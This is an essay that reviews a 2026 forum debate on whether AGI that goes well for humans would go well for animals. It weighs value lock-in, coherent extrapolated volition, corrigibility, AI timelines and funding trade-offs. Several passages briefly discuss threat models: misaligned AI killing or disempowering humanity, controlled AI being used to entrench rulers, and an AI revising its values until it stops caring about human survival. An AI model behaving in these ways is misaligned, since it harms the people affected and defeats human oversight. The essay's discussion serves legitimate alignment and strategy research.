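From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). They wrote 18 posts, according to the organiser's selection, *Best of*, and voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement. One reader, Steven Rouk, said the final chart showed a small majority on the "disagree" side. Many voters mostly disagreed and many slightly agreed, but few mostly agreed.

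The voters were self-selected users of a forum where concern for animals is unusually common, and none of them could know how superintelligence will turn out. The result is mainly evidence that people who have thought about the question are divided. A common reason for disagreeing was that earlier technologies had helped people and harmed animals. Others said that most people care too little about animals, or feared that present values would become permanent or that settlers would take wildlife to other planets. Those who agreed usually expected better food to replace meat, or an aligned AI to reason its way to caring about animals.

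Some of the disagreement was about what the statement meant. In Tremlett's thread, the forecaster Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for people also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this because developers may align AI by having it imitate the values of about 2025, and the fate of animals would then depend on how human morals developed afterwards. On the evidential reading, the question is what to expect for animals if we know only that AGI went well for people. Wildeford thought this outcome would suggest great wealth and rapid technological progress, which would probably move society away from factory farming. He voted near the middle because he gave weight to both readings.

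Factory farming could end in most futures that are good for people even if alignment research does nothing for animals. Similarly, someone who hears that a town got rich in the 1920s can guess that it had fewer working horses by 1960, even though getting rid of horses didn't make it rich.

Eckerström Liedholm estimated a 30 percent chance that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for people. He started from 50 percent, as someone with no information might. He then lowered his estimate because he expects developers to align AI with something like the average person's present values, which allow factory farming and might become permanent. He would raise it given strong evidence that people would keep extending their moral concern after AGI.

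His definitions also lower the number. He counts AGI as going well for people if they are at least as well off as they are now, which includes fairly disappointing futures. For animals, good experiences must outweigh bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today. Ending every factory farm wouldn't be enough if most wild animals still led miserable lives. Lee Wall, by contrast, says AGI hasn't gone well for people if a few of them hold all the power or if present values become permanent. That rules out many of the futures that Eckerström Liedholm is worried about, so the two could give very different numbers even if they expect similar futures.

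Jim Buhler voted 0 percent to show that he thinks nobody is justified in believing either answer, not that he thinks AGI would be bad for animals. He argues that farms exist only because people are in charge, so work that stops AI from wiping out humanity will keep farming going for at least a while. That work would be good for animals overall only if it helped wild animals more than it harmed farmed ones. But people might never try to help wild animals, or their attempts might make things worse. They might also change the number of wild animals by accident, without knowing whether more or fewer would be better. Buhler sees no reason to trust an estimate of 65 percent over one of 37 percent, and thinks people shouldn't choose what to work on by assuming either answer.

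Buhler's argument is convincing about wild animals but less so about farmed animals, because there is evidence about prices, laws and what people like to eat, even if it is hard to apply to superintelligence. He also compares a future with people in charge to one in which AI has killed or disempowered them. On that comparison, the end of factory farming doesn't count as a benefit of AI safety, because without farmers the farms would have closed anyway. But somebody who asks whether superintelligence would end factory farming usually wants to know whether animals will be better off than they are today.

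### Where an estimate of 70 percent comes from

Michael Dickens gives the clearest calculation in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He once expected researchers to align AI with something like coherent extrapolated volition, and thought this AI would recognise factory farming as wrong. He has become less sure because AI companies now mostly train models on human feedback and written lists of values.

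He sees two ways people could end up with an aligned superintelligence. The first is that they solve alignment properly, which he thinks would need more time. He gives a 15 percent chance that AI progress is slow and another 15 percent that humanity decides to hold off, so he puts this route at 30 percent. The second is that today's techniques are good enough, which he puts at 15 percent. In the remaining 55 percent, either misaligned AI kills everyone or his whole way of thinking about AI is wrong.

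Dickens gives a proper solution an 80 percent chance of being good for animals, and today's techniques 50 percent. The chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals is then

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.70

The division by 0.45 leaves out the futures in which nobody builds an aligned superintelligence. The result is an average of 80 and 50 percent, in which the 80 counts twice as much because Dickens thinks the first route is twice as likely. Changing one opinion at a time gives quite different answers:

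| Change | Chance of a good outcome for animals |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| AI progress will not be slow, so the first route gets 15% rather than 30% | 65% |
| Today's techniques have a 20% chance of being good for animals, rather than 50% | 60% |
| A proper solution has a 50% chance of being good for animals, rather than 80% | 50% |

The first of these changes is easy to defend, since AI progress has shown no sign of stalling since Dickens wrote. Somebody could keep the original odds for each route and still get down to Eckerström Liedholm's 30 percent by giving a proper solution a 40 percent chance of being good for animals and today's techniques a 10 percent chance. They would then have to believe that even a proper solution to alignment would probably not be good for animals.

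Dickens also thinks the methods most likely to produce an aligned superintelligence are the ones most likely to be good for animals. If so, a future that is good for people and bad for animals is less likely than it seems, because methods that neglect animals would tend to work out badly for people too. But he thinks most alignment research now goes into the less promising methods, so if those work, animals could still do badly.

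All of these percentages are personal judgements. Dickens called his post speculation, and Eckerström Liedholm had spent only a few days on his. Dickens voted on a statement that AGI would "probably" go well for animals, which was defined as a 70 percent chance. That matched his own estimate, so he wondered whether to put himself in the middle of the scale. He chose 50 percent for today's techniques because he saw no strong reason to pick another number, not because of any evidence about animals.

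## Could today's values become permanent?

As long as people can still change their minds and correct their AI, a bad start only delays improvement. If an aligned superintelligence ignored farm animals for fifty years because the people it served ignored them, about 4 trillion land animals would die at today's rate of slaughter, and then people might tell it to stop. If those people's values had become permanent, nobody would tell it to stop, and a million years of slaughter at the same rate would kill 20,000 times as many animals. Even a 1 percent chance of that would mean 200 times as many expected deaths as the fifty-year delay.

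Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. No human institution has lasted anything like a million years. They use "value lock-in" to mean that, after some point in time, powerful people could end up with only a few of the many values that were possible before it. The people in power might still be able to change course, but they wouldn't want to.

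### How values could last

Laws and religions drift partly because each generation reinterprets them. An AI's goals are data, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose its owners keep three copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit between checks, the chance that two copies have an error in that bit is about three in a trillion.

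An AI that keeps learning might still start to interpret its goals differently. Its owners could store the original version and restart it from time to time to check on later versions. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

The AI would also need the means to enforce those goals. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but robots built to uphold a constitution would not refuse, and they could stop anyone from building robots with other goals. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could inspect the other's AIs.

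Many regimes have ended when their leaders died. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Values could also outlast the people who hold them, if parents could choose their children's moral beliefs or a government could design citizens who agreed with it. Some people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party, perhaps to prove their loyalty.

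Rivals and new inventions have brought down past regimes. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology. Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence may have this advantage across whole star systems, in which case whoever reached them first could keep them.

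Rulers wouldn't need all of this at once. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, and then for the next 40. A regime with a 20 percent chance of falling in each period has only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten periods. But if it halves the risk each period, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on, it has about a 65 percent chance of lasting forever.

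Most of these mechanisms depend on alignment working. If engineers can make an AI reliably pursue the goals they intended, they can probably keep it pursuing them, so success at alignment makes lock-in easier. It is much less certain that anyone would use AI to lock in their values. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible. MacAskill expects some people to try, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and because giving up power can look reckless to someone who fears what their opponents would do with it. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, and that most of that reduction will come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

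### A superintelligence built in 1800

Suppose somebody had built a superintelligence in 1800, aligned it to the values most people held at the time, and made those values permanent. About a third of the world's billion people lived in China, so the AI would have had to learn more from Chinese villagers than from British members of Parliament.

The AI would almost certainly have kept some form of slavery. Nearly 900,000 of the 5.3 million people in the United States were enslaved, landowners in Russia held millions of serfs, and many rich families in Asia kept bonded servants. There were no polls of the world's population, but apart from the enslaved themselves and a small number of campaigners, few people seem to have thought that all slavery should end. The AI would probably have crushed the revolution in Haiti, where enslaved people were freeing themselves.

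Women would have stayed under the authority of fathers and husbands. In England, the law gave a husband most of what his wife earned or owned. Many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet, and no country let women vote in national elections.

In April 1800, the House of Commons voted 43 to 41 against banning bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull for entertainment. Many Hindus, Jains and Buddhists objected to killing animals, so the AI might have protected some animals better than Parliament did. Factory farms did not exist yet, but an AI that had learned that animals are there for people to use would have had little reason not to invent them once its principals asked for cheaper meat.

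The same AI would probably have wiped out smallpox within a few years, because hardly anyone wanted the disease to continue. Enslaved people would have been healthier, but they would have remained enslaved. Lock-in is therefore a much greater threat to animals, whose treatment most people accept, than to work on malaria, which nearly everyone already wants to end.

The thought experiment shows that widespread confidence is poor evidence that a value deserves to be permanent. It doesn't show that people today are as badly wrong as people were in 1800, or what they are wrong about. It relies on examples that later generations rejected, and any generation whose values have changed will think its ancestors were mistaken. The effect of making values permanent also depends on what counts as a value. Many slaveholders professed to believe that people should treat others as they would like to be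 treated, and an AI that took this belief more seriously than they did might have freed everyone.

### Was slavery bound to end?

Drawing heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery was not at all certain to disappear. If it had been, the example of 1800 would be less worrying, because that would suggest that moral mistakes tend to correct themselves.

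*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how historians have explained Britain's abolition of slavery. Research in the 1970s found that Atlantic slavery stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. This undercut Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Brown points instead to the American Revolution, which made slavery and freedom political questions and left Britons unsure what their empire was for. Evangelicals found that opposing the slave trade helped them make piety fashionable, and Quakers found that it helped them gain a clearer identity. A small group in London began campaigning in the late 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

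Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was very unlikely given conditions in the eighteenth century, though he accepts that nobody can prove this. He knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery.

Reviewers disputed this part of MacAskill's book more than almost any other. *What We Owe the Past* accuses him of a "strangely naive understanding of history". Some critics think industrial employers would eventually have preferred paid workers. Brown has moved a little towards the critics. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he gives more weight than he once did to the Enlightenment and to a new respect for strong feeling, which made people who already disliked slavery dislike it more. These broad trends didn't depend on the events of one decade, so they make abolition look less like an accident.

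Almost every country has now banned slavery, but many did so under British pressure, so we can't treat every ban as a conclusion that a society reached independently. Enslaved people also resisted constantly, and in Haiti they won their freedom. Chickens can't resist in this way, so if slavery ended by luck, ending factory farming may take even more luck.

In one way, though, animal advocates start from a position similar to that of the early abolitionists. Most Britons who thought about slavery before the 1780s sensed it was wrong, but it happened far away and they did nothing about it. Brown says ideals weren't enough until important people also found abolition useful. If he is right, cheap cultivated meat might help animals as much as a better moral argument.

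### Would better-informed people agree?

Optimists reply that a superintelligence would speed up moral progress by correcting people's mistakes. Much moral disagreement is about facts. A planter who believed that enslaved people didn't mind their condition was wrong, and a shopper who thinks hens feel no pain probably is too. An AI could explain these mistakes to everyone and find errors of logic that no philosopher has noticed. Attitudes to women, democracy and civil rights have also moved in roughly the same direction in many countries.

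In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that the trend toward liberal values will continue after AGI. It may have been a single wave that began in a few powerful countries, or industrial economies may have rewarded those values because they needed educated workers. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

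People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful whatever else someone wants. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and may disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

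Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths to converge on. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, but people might not like them or act on them. A planter could accept that slavery was wrong and still keep his slaves, just as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. If there are no moral truths, it is hard to see why people who start with different values and reflect in different ways would all end up with the same values.

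Disagreement about the best possible future matters less for factory farms and poverty, because people can agree to end both without resolving it. To close factory farms, people who already dislike them would need to dislike them enough to act, or have a cheap alternative. Better information may do less for wild animals, because someone can know exactly how a gazelle dies and still want people to leave the wilderness alone.

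### Acting on what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to try to avoid choosing values in advance. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred will realise that, in an important sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", and then act only where those wishes agreed.

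Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be much more willing to prevent something than to impose something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, that may be a reason not to destroy any cheesecake, but it isn't a good reason to fill the world with it.

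Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the purpose of CEV with an example similar to the one about 1800. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. With CEV, they could have avoided imposing that goal on later generations.

Arbital proposes counting the wishes of everyone now alive, including young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not those of other mammals. It argues that if people would care about animals after enough thought, the AI would find this out and protect them. If people would not, including animals would build in a mistake. It adds that animals' wishes might be very strange once an AI had extrapolated them. Also, "everyone alive" is a simple rule that people could agree on without fighting, and animals can't withdraw their support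 from the project or be angry at being left out.

That last reason is about power rather than morality. Infants and isolated tribes can't withdraw their support either, yet Arbital's proposal includes them, partly because leaving them out would be unkind. One reader objected that it isn't obvious we should count only the living, or count them equally. The rich might want their votes weighted by influence, and others might want to include the dead or every creature whose wishes could be extrapolated.

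Another objection is that people's wishes might conflict. According to Arbital, this will probably matter little for farm animals. Once superintelligence has made everyone rich, few people will gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. That is plausible for caged hens but less so for wildlife. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility that some people would still want untouched nature, or a pastoral life among unmodified animals, after any amount of reflection. They might feel as strongly as those who want to end wild animal suffering. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raised a similar objection in *CEV*, though by 2014 he had become more sympathetic to the idea as a compromise between people with different values.

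The rules for combining people's wishes can also lead to very bad outcomes. Suppose that if people fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random and does whatever they want. Suppose also that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's ideal world is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery's average value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand control of all resources in return for not creating hell, and the rest would have reason to accept. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that it rules out using the lottery as the starting point.

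Finally, most people might remain selfish after reflection and be happy to own artificial minds as slaves. Arbital suggests giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of those who built the AI. But the builders might then block changes they ought to accept. If ancient Greeks had built the AI and looked at the result in advance, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in it, and might have overridden it. If they had refused to look, they could have missed an error that killed everyone. Yudkowsky considers CEV far too difficult for a first superintelligence.

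### Fixed values or obedient AI

Developers who want to avoid making today's mistakes permanent can build a *corrigible* AI, which follows its principals' instructions and lets them correct it or change its goals. If the British government had used such an AI in 1800, the AI would have helped protect the slave trade until 1807, and then helped the navy hunt slave ships. An AI with values fixed in 1800 would have kept protecting the trade.

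But a corrigible AI might also have prevented Parliament from abolishing the slave trade in 1807. The government could have used it to predict which petitions would spread, discredit the people behind them and stop revolts in the colonies before they began. Corrigibility leaves room for values to change only if the people who control the AI can still be persuaded or voted out.

Leaving values open to change also gives every later generation a chance to make its own values permanent. If there is a 5 percent chance in each generation that the people in command do this, it is more likely than not that somebody will have done it after 14 generations.

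Developers can combine the two approaches by fixing a few prohibitions and leaving everything else open to correction. A ban on helping anyone seize power would protect people's ability to change their minds later. But somebody has to choose the prohibitions. In 1800 they might well have included a ban on taking people's property, and many legislators would have counted slaves as property.

### Buying time

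MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested a *long reflection*. Once humanity is safe from immediate catastrophe, it would spend decades or even centuries discussing what to aim for before doing anything irreversible. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling other star systems or redesigning their children, and an authority strong enough to do that everywhere could also make itself permanent. Animals might also keep suffering in factory farms during the wait. Closing the farms first would settle one of the questions people had meant to discuss.

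Rules that expire or can be amended are more familiar. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed. Slavery itself had no expiry date, and abolishing it by amendment required the approval of three quarters of the states. The 15 states that allowed slavery in 1860 would be enough to block an amendment even today, when there are 50 states. It took a civil war to get the amendment through. Making amendments easier would have helped to abolish slavery, but it would also help a future ruler remove other people's rights.

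Society could also try to keep improving without deciding on a destination. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* defends this approach but concedes that it might lead to a world that is very good but well short of the best. Society might get stuck there if every small change made things worse and only a large one would help.

People could instead ask a superintelligence to investigate morality for them. Some philosophers argue that evolution gave people their moral beliefs because these helped their ancestors survive and have children, not because they were true. Dale and Saad warn in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that an AI convinced by this argument might drastically revise its values, and perhaps stop caring about human survival. The people in charge of it could keep the right to reject its conclusions, but they would be most tempted to reject those that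 required the biggest sacrifices from them, as a planter would have rejected advice to free his slaves. If they gave up that right, they would have to live permanently with conclusions they might not be able to understand or check.

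## Does it follow that other problems can wait for AI?

Even if people keep the power to change their minds and an aligned superintelligence ends malaria, children will still die of the disease before it arrives. One commenter on Albert's post, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, pointed out that even if AGI were certain to come in five years and eradicate every disease, donations to malaria charities could save children in the meantime. Albert agreed that the charities would be worth funding in that case, but he puts AI first because nobody knows whether it will go well.

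Someone sure that an aligned superintelligence was coming would have no reason to fund alignment research, which would succeed anyway, but would still have a reason to buy bed nets. If AI will solve other problems, work on them may be less valuable, but the case for working on AI has to come from the chance that AI goes badly. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a 2025 post by researchers at Rethink Priorities, similarly notes that anyone who trusts AI to solve everything could trust it to solve AI safety too.

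### How much the work would still be worth

Suppose some work prevents *h* units of harm a year. Let *T* be the number of years until superintelligence arrives, and *L* the number of years after that for which the work would otherwise have gone on helping. Let *p* be the chance that the problem ends when superintelligence arrives, for whatever reason. The work is then worth

h × [T + (1 − p) × L]

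If *T* is 5 and *L* is 30, the work is worth 35*h* when superintelligence makes no difference to the problem. Its value falls to 20*h* if *p* is 0.5 and to 8*h* if *p* is 0.9. The work therefore keeps almost a quarter of its value even for someone who is 90 percent sure that the problem will end.

Pessimists about AI also have a high *p*, because malaria would end if everybody died. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) puts the chance of human extinction at 25 percent or more on the present path. If the chance is 25 percent, and malaria has a 60 percent chance of ending if people survive, then *p* is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the work is worth 14*h*.

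The formula assumes that the work prevents the same amount of harm each year, but AI could increase that amount. The Rethink Priorities researchers give the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. This does only a little good while few people know how to make such weapons, but it would do much more if anyone could learn how from AI. If the work prevented three times as much harm each year after superintelligence as before, and *p* was 0.5, it would be worth 50*h*, more than if nobody ever built superintelligence.

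### One year or twenty-four?

Forecasts of *T* vary widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless people deliberately slow it down. That makes *T* about one year. The group changed its forecasts in November mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a large speed-up from AI less than a 4 percent chance of appearing by November.

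The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050, which makes *T* about 24 years. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Apart from the cost limit, this definition is easier to meet than one that requires beating the top experts, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain why the survey's date is so much later.

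The panel's date is probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, though experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The AI Futures Project has a better record, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers none of the groups that make these forecasts especially reliable, so it would be unwise to plan for only one value of *T*.

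### Bed nets and courts

A bed net lasts about three years. Reforming a country's courts might take ten years and then help people for another 25. The table shows how much of its value each would keep if superintelligence had a 90 percent chance of ending the problem as soon as it arrived.

| Work | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Court reform | 10% | 10% | 60% |

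The 40 percent figure for bed nets is too low, because even a superintelligence would need time to end malaria. Somebody would have to test, make and distribute whatever it invented. If that took only two years, nets bought today would wear out before they became unnecessary. So even a donor who believes the most aggressive forecasts has little reason to stop buying nets.

Court reform loses most of its value if superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of fixing the courts, because nearly all of the reform's benefits come later. But 90 percent is probably too high. Nobody would use AI to protect malaria, as the Rethink Priorities researchers point out, whereas officials who take bribes would use it to protect themselves. If the chance is only 50 percent, the reform keeps half its value even when *T* is 1. The reform might also matter more than before if AI made farmers' land valuable enough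 to steal. But it could become useless while the problem continued, for example if the government that adopted it collapsed.

Poverty may also last long after AI becomes very capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, and expected the American economy to grow by only about 4 percent a year. That scenario falls short of superintelligence, and forecasters have underestimated AI before. But Todd notes that most of them have so far been right to expect little effect on GDP and employment.

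### Slow campaigns for animals

Animal advocates face the same choice between quick and slow work. In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West advised the charity Anima International on how AI should change animal advocacy. They work mostly on AI rather than animals and spent only about three days on the question. They concluded that radical changes were not yet justified, and they were sceptical of most proposals for helping animals after AI has transformed the world. They found some ideas fairly promising, enough for a researcher to look into but not enough for large amounts of money. They would count such a project as worth roughly nothing unless there was a specific reason to think it would still work in such a strange world.

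Vaintrob and West advise "no radical changes" to ordinary campaigns, but their advice is more disruptive than that sounds, because they would heavily discount anything that takes ten years or more to help animals. An analysis of Anima's work in Poland had assumed that companies' promises to treat animals better would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Vaintrob and West made a rough allowance for AI, the median fell to nine years. One commenter objected that people may still want cheap, convenient food after enormous changes, and that McDonald's would then have no obvious reason to drop its cage-free egg promise. West replied that the promise might survive, but that advocates shouldn't assume it will stay as valuable.

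Vaintrob and West were most interested in preventing decisions that might become permanent. For example, American law directs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced a rule like that indefinitely, it could keep factory farms open after people had stopped wanting the meat. Vaintrob and West hadn't found a specific project to recommend, though.

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* calls for bigger changes. It argues that even campaigns to change companies' policies, which often take three to five years, may be too slow, and that advocates who want quick results could help shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter now. But the post's author, a long-time animal advocate who has moved towards AI safety, is wary of all advocates pursuing quick results. If campaigners gave up on abolishing factory farming, it would be more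 likely to exist when transformative AI arrived. If values became permanent around then, a slow campaign that succeeded just in time could be worth far more than the formula implies.

### Saving the money for later

Some donors think AI will change the world so much that they should save their money until they can see what is needed. They might also get richer by investing in AI. If an investment grows by 20 percent a year, after five years it could buy 2.5 times as many bed nets. But if there is a 90 percent chance that malaria has ended by then, a donor who waits can expect to prevent only a quarter as much malaria as by giving now. The more confident donors are that AI will end malaria, the less reason they have to delay giving to malaria charities.

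Waiting also harms organisations, because experienced staff leave when the work stops. The Rethink Priorities researchers worry that nobody who knew how to use AI's help would then be left.

### What an extra dollar does for AI

Work on malaria could keep all its value and still do less good than work on AI. A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* called this the main argument for putting AI first, and complained that the post had ignored it. The researchers replied that they meant only to dispute the claim that AI makes other work useless, though they doubted that AI always matters more.

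To compare spending on AI safety with spending on other problems, we need to know how much an extra dollar improves the odds that AI goes well. GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do, estimates that saving a life with bed nets costs roughly 5,000 dollars, so a million dollars saves about 200 people. Suppose the danger is that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. A million dollars spent on AI safety would then save as many people, on average, if it reduced that risk by one in 40 million. If 10 billion dollars would cut the risk by one percentage point, and each million contributed equally, a million dollars would save 8,000 people on average, 40 times as many as bed nets.

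But nobody has measured how much a dollar changes the risk. One person replying to Albert thought that their own extra dollar or hour would have no expected effect on AGI, while it could do some good in global health. Albert admitted he had no good answer for what the average person in the movement could do, beyond suggestions such as a career in AI policy. Another commenter, John Huang, thought that anyone serious about aligning AI with humanity should first try to make governments and companies serve the public, which would make improving democracy a form of alignment work.

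Work on AI safety can also backfire, for example by making AI more useful and so bringing dangerous systems sooner. If a project has a 55 percent chance of reducing the risk and a 45 percent chance of increasing it by the same amount, its average benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. In the example, a million dollars would then save an average of 800 people, still four times as many as bed nets would. But sensible people could easily differ by five percentage points on such a guess, and if the chances were 50–50, the money would save nobody on average.

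People also disagree about which work on AI is short of money and staff. Dickens says that companies and investors put about 100 times as much money into making AI more capable as anyone puts into alignment, which suggests that alignment researchers still have promising things to try. But spending on that scale could also overwhelm whatever they achieve. MacAskill argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that an extra person would usually do more good working on a neglected problem, such as stopping someone from using AI to seize power, than on technical safety.

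A short *T* also reduces the value of work on AI that takes years to have an effect. If superintelligence arrives next year, a student who needs three years of training will be too late to help, and an experienced malaria researcher may do more good by continuing to work on malaria than by switching to AI.

### Alignment or animals?

Dickens built a model that compares a dollar spent on alignment in general with one spent on making sure an aligned AI cares about animals. He assumed that a dollar does more good when a problem is cheaper to solve, and guessed that the animal problem would be 3 to 30 times cheaper. He also guessed that early spending on it would attract other people and money, multiplying its effect by 1 to 10.

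The work on animals helps only if somebody solves alignment, which has a 12 percent chance in the model, and if aligned AI would otherwise have been bad for animals, which Dickens gives a 30 percent chance. Together, these leave a 3.6 percent chance that the work is needed. Even so, in the model, a dollar spent on it does 2.7 times as much for animals as a dollar spent on general alignment. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 0.34 to 7.9 times.

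If early spending attracts nobody else, general alignment instead does 1.5 times as much for animals. Dickens assumed that a bad outcome for animals would be only 1 to 10 percent as bad as a good one would be good. He says that if people might fill other planets with suffering wildlife, the bad outcome could reasonably count at least 100 times as much as the good one, which would strongly favour the work on animals. He calls the choice close. His first priority is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

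### Putting AI first even if it won't solve everything

The best case for putting AI first is that AI safety might stop 8 billion people from being killed, which is why it did well in the comparison with bed nets. That case holds even if AI never cures a disease or solves any other problem. Extinction would also kill the children whom malaria charities had saved. If superintelligence turns out to be 24 years away, donors can return to malaria next year. But after the first superintelligence is built, nobody can go back and change who controls it or what values it has.

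If AI won't help the poor and animals by default, there is more useful work to do on AI. People could campaign for poor countries to share in its profits, try to shorten the delay before those countries can use it, or persuade AI companies to give some weight to the interests of hens. So someone who cares most about poverty or animals could work on AI because they doubt alignment alone would be enough.
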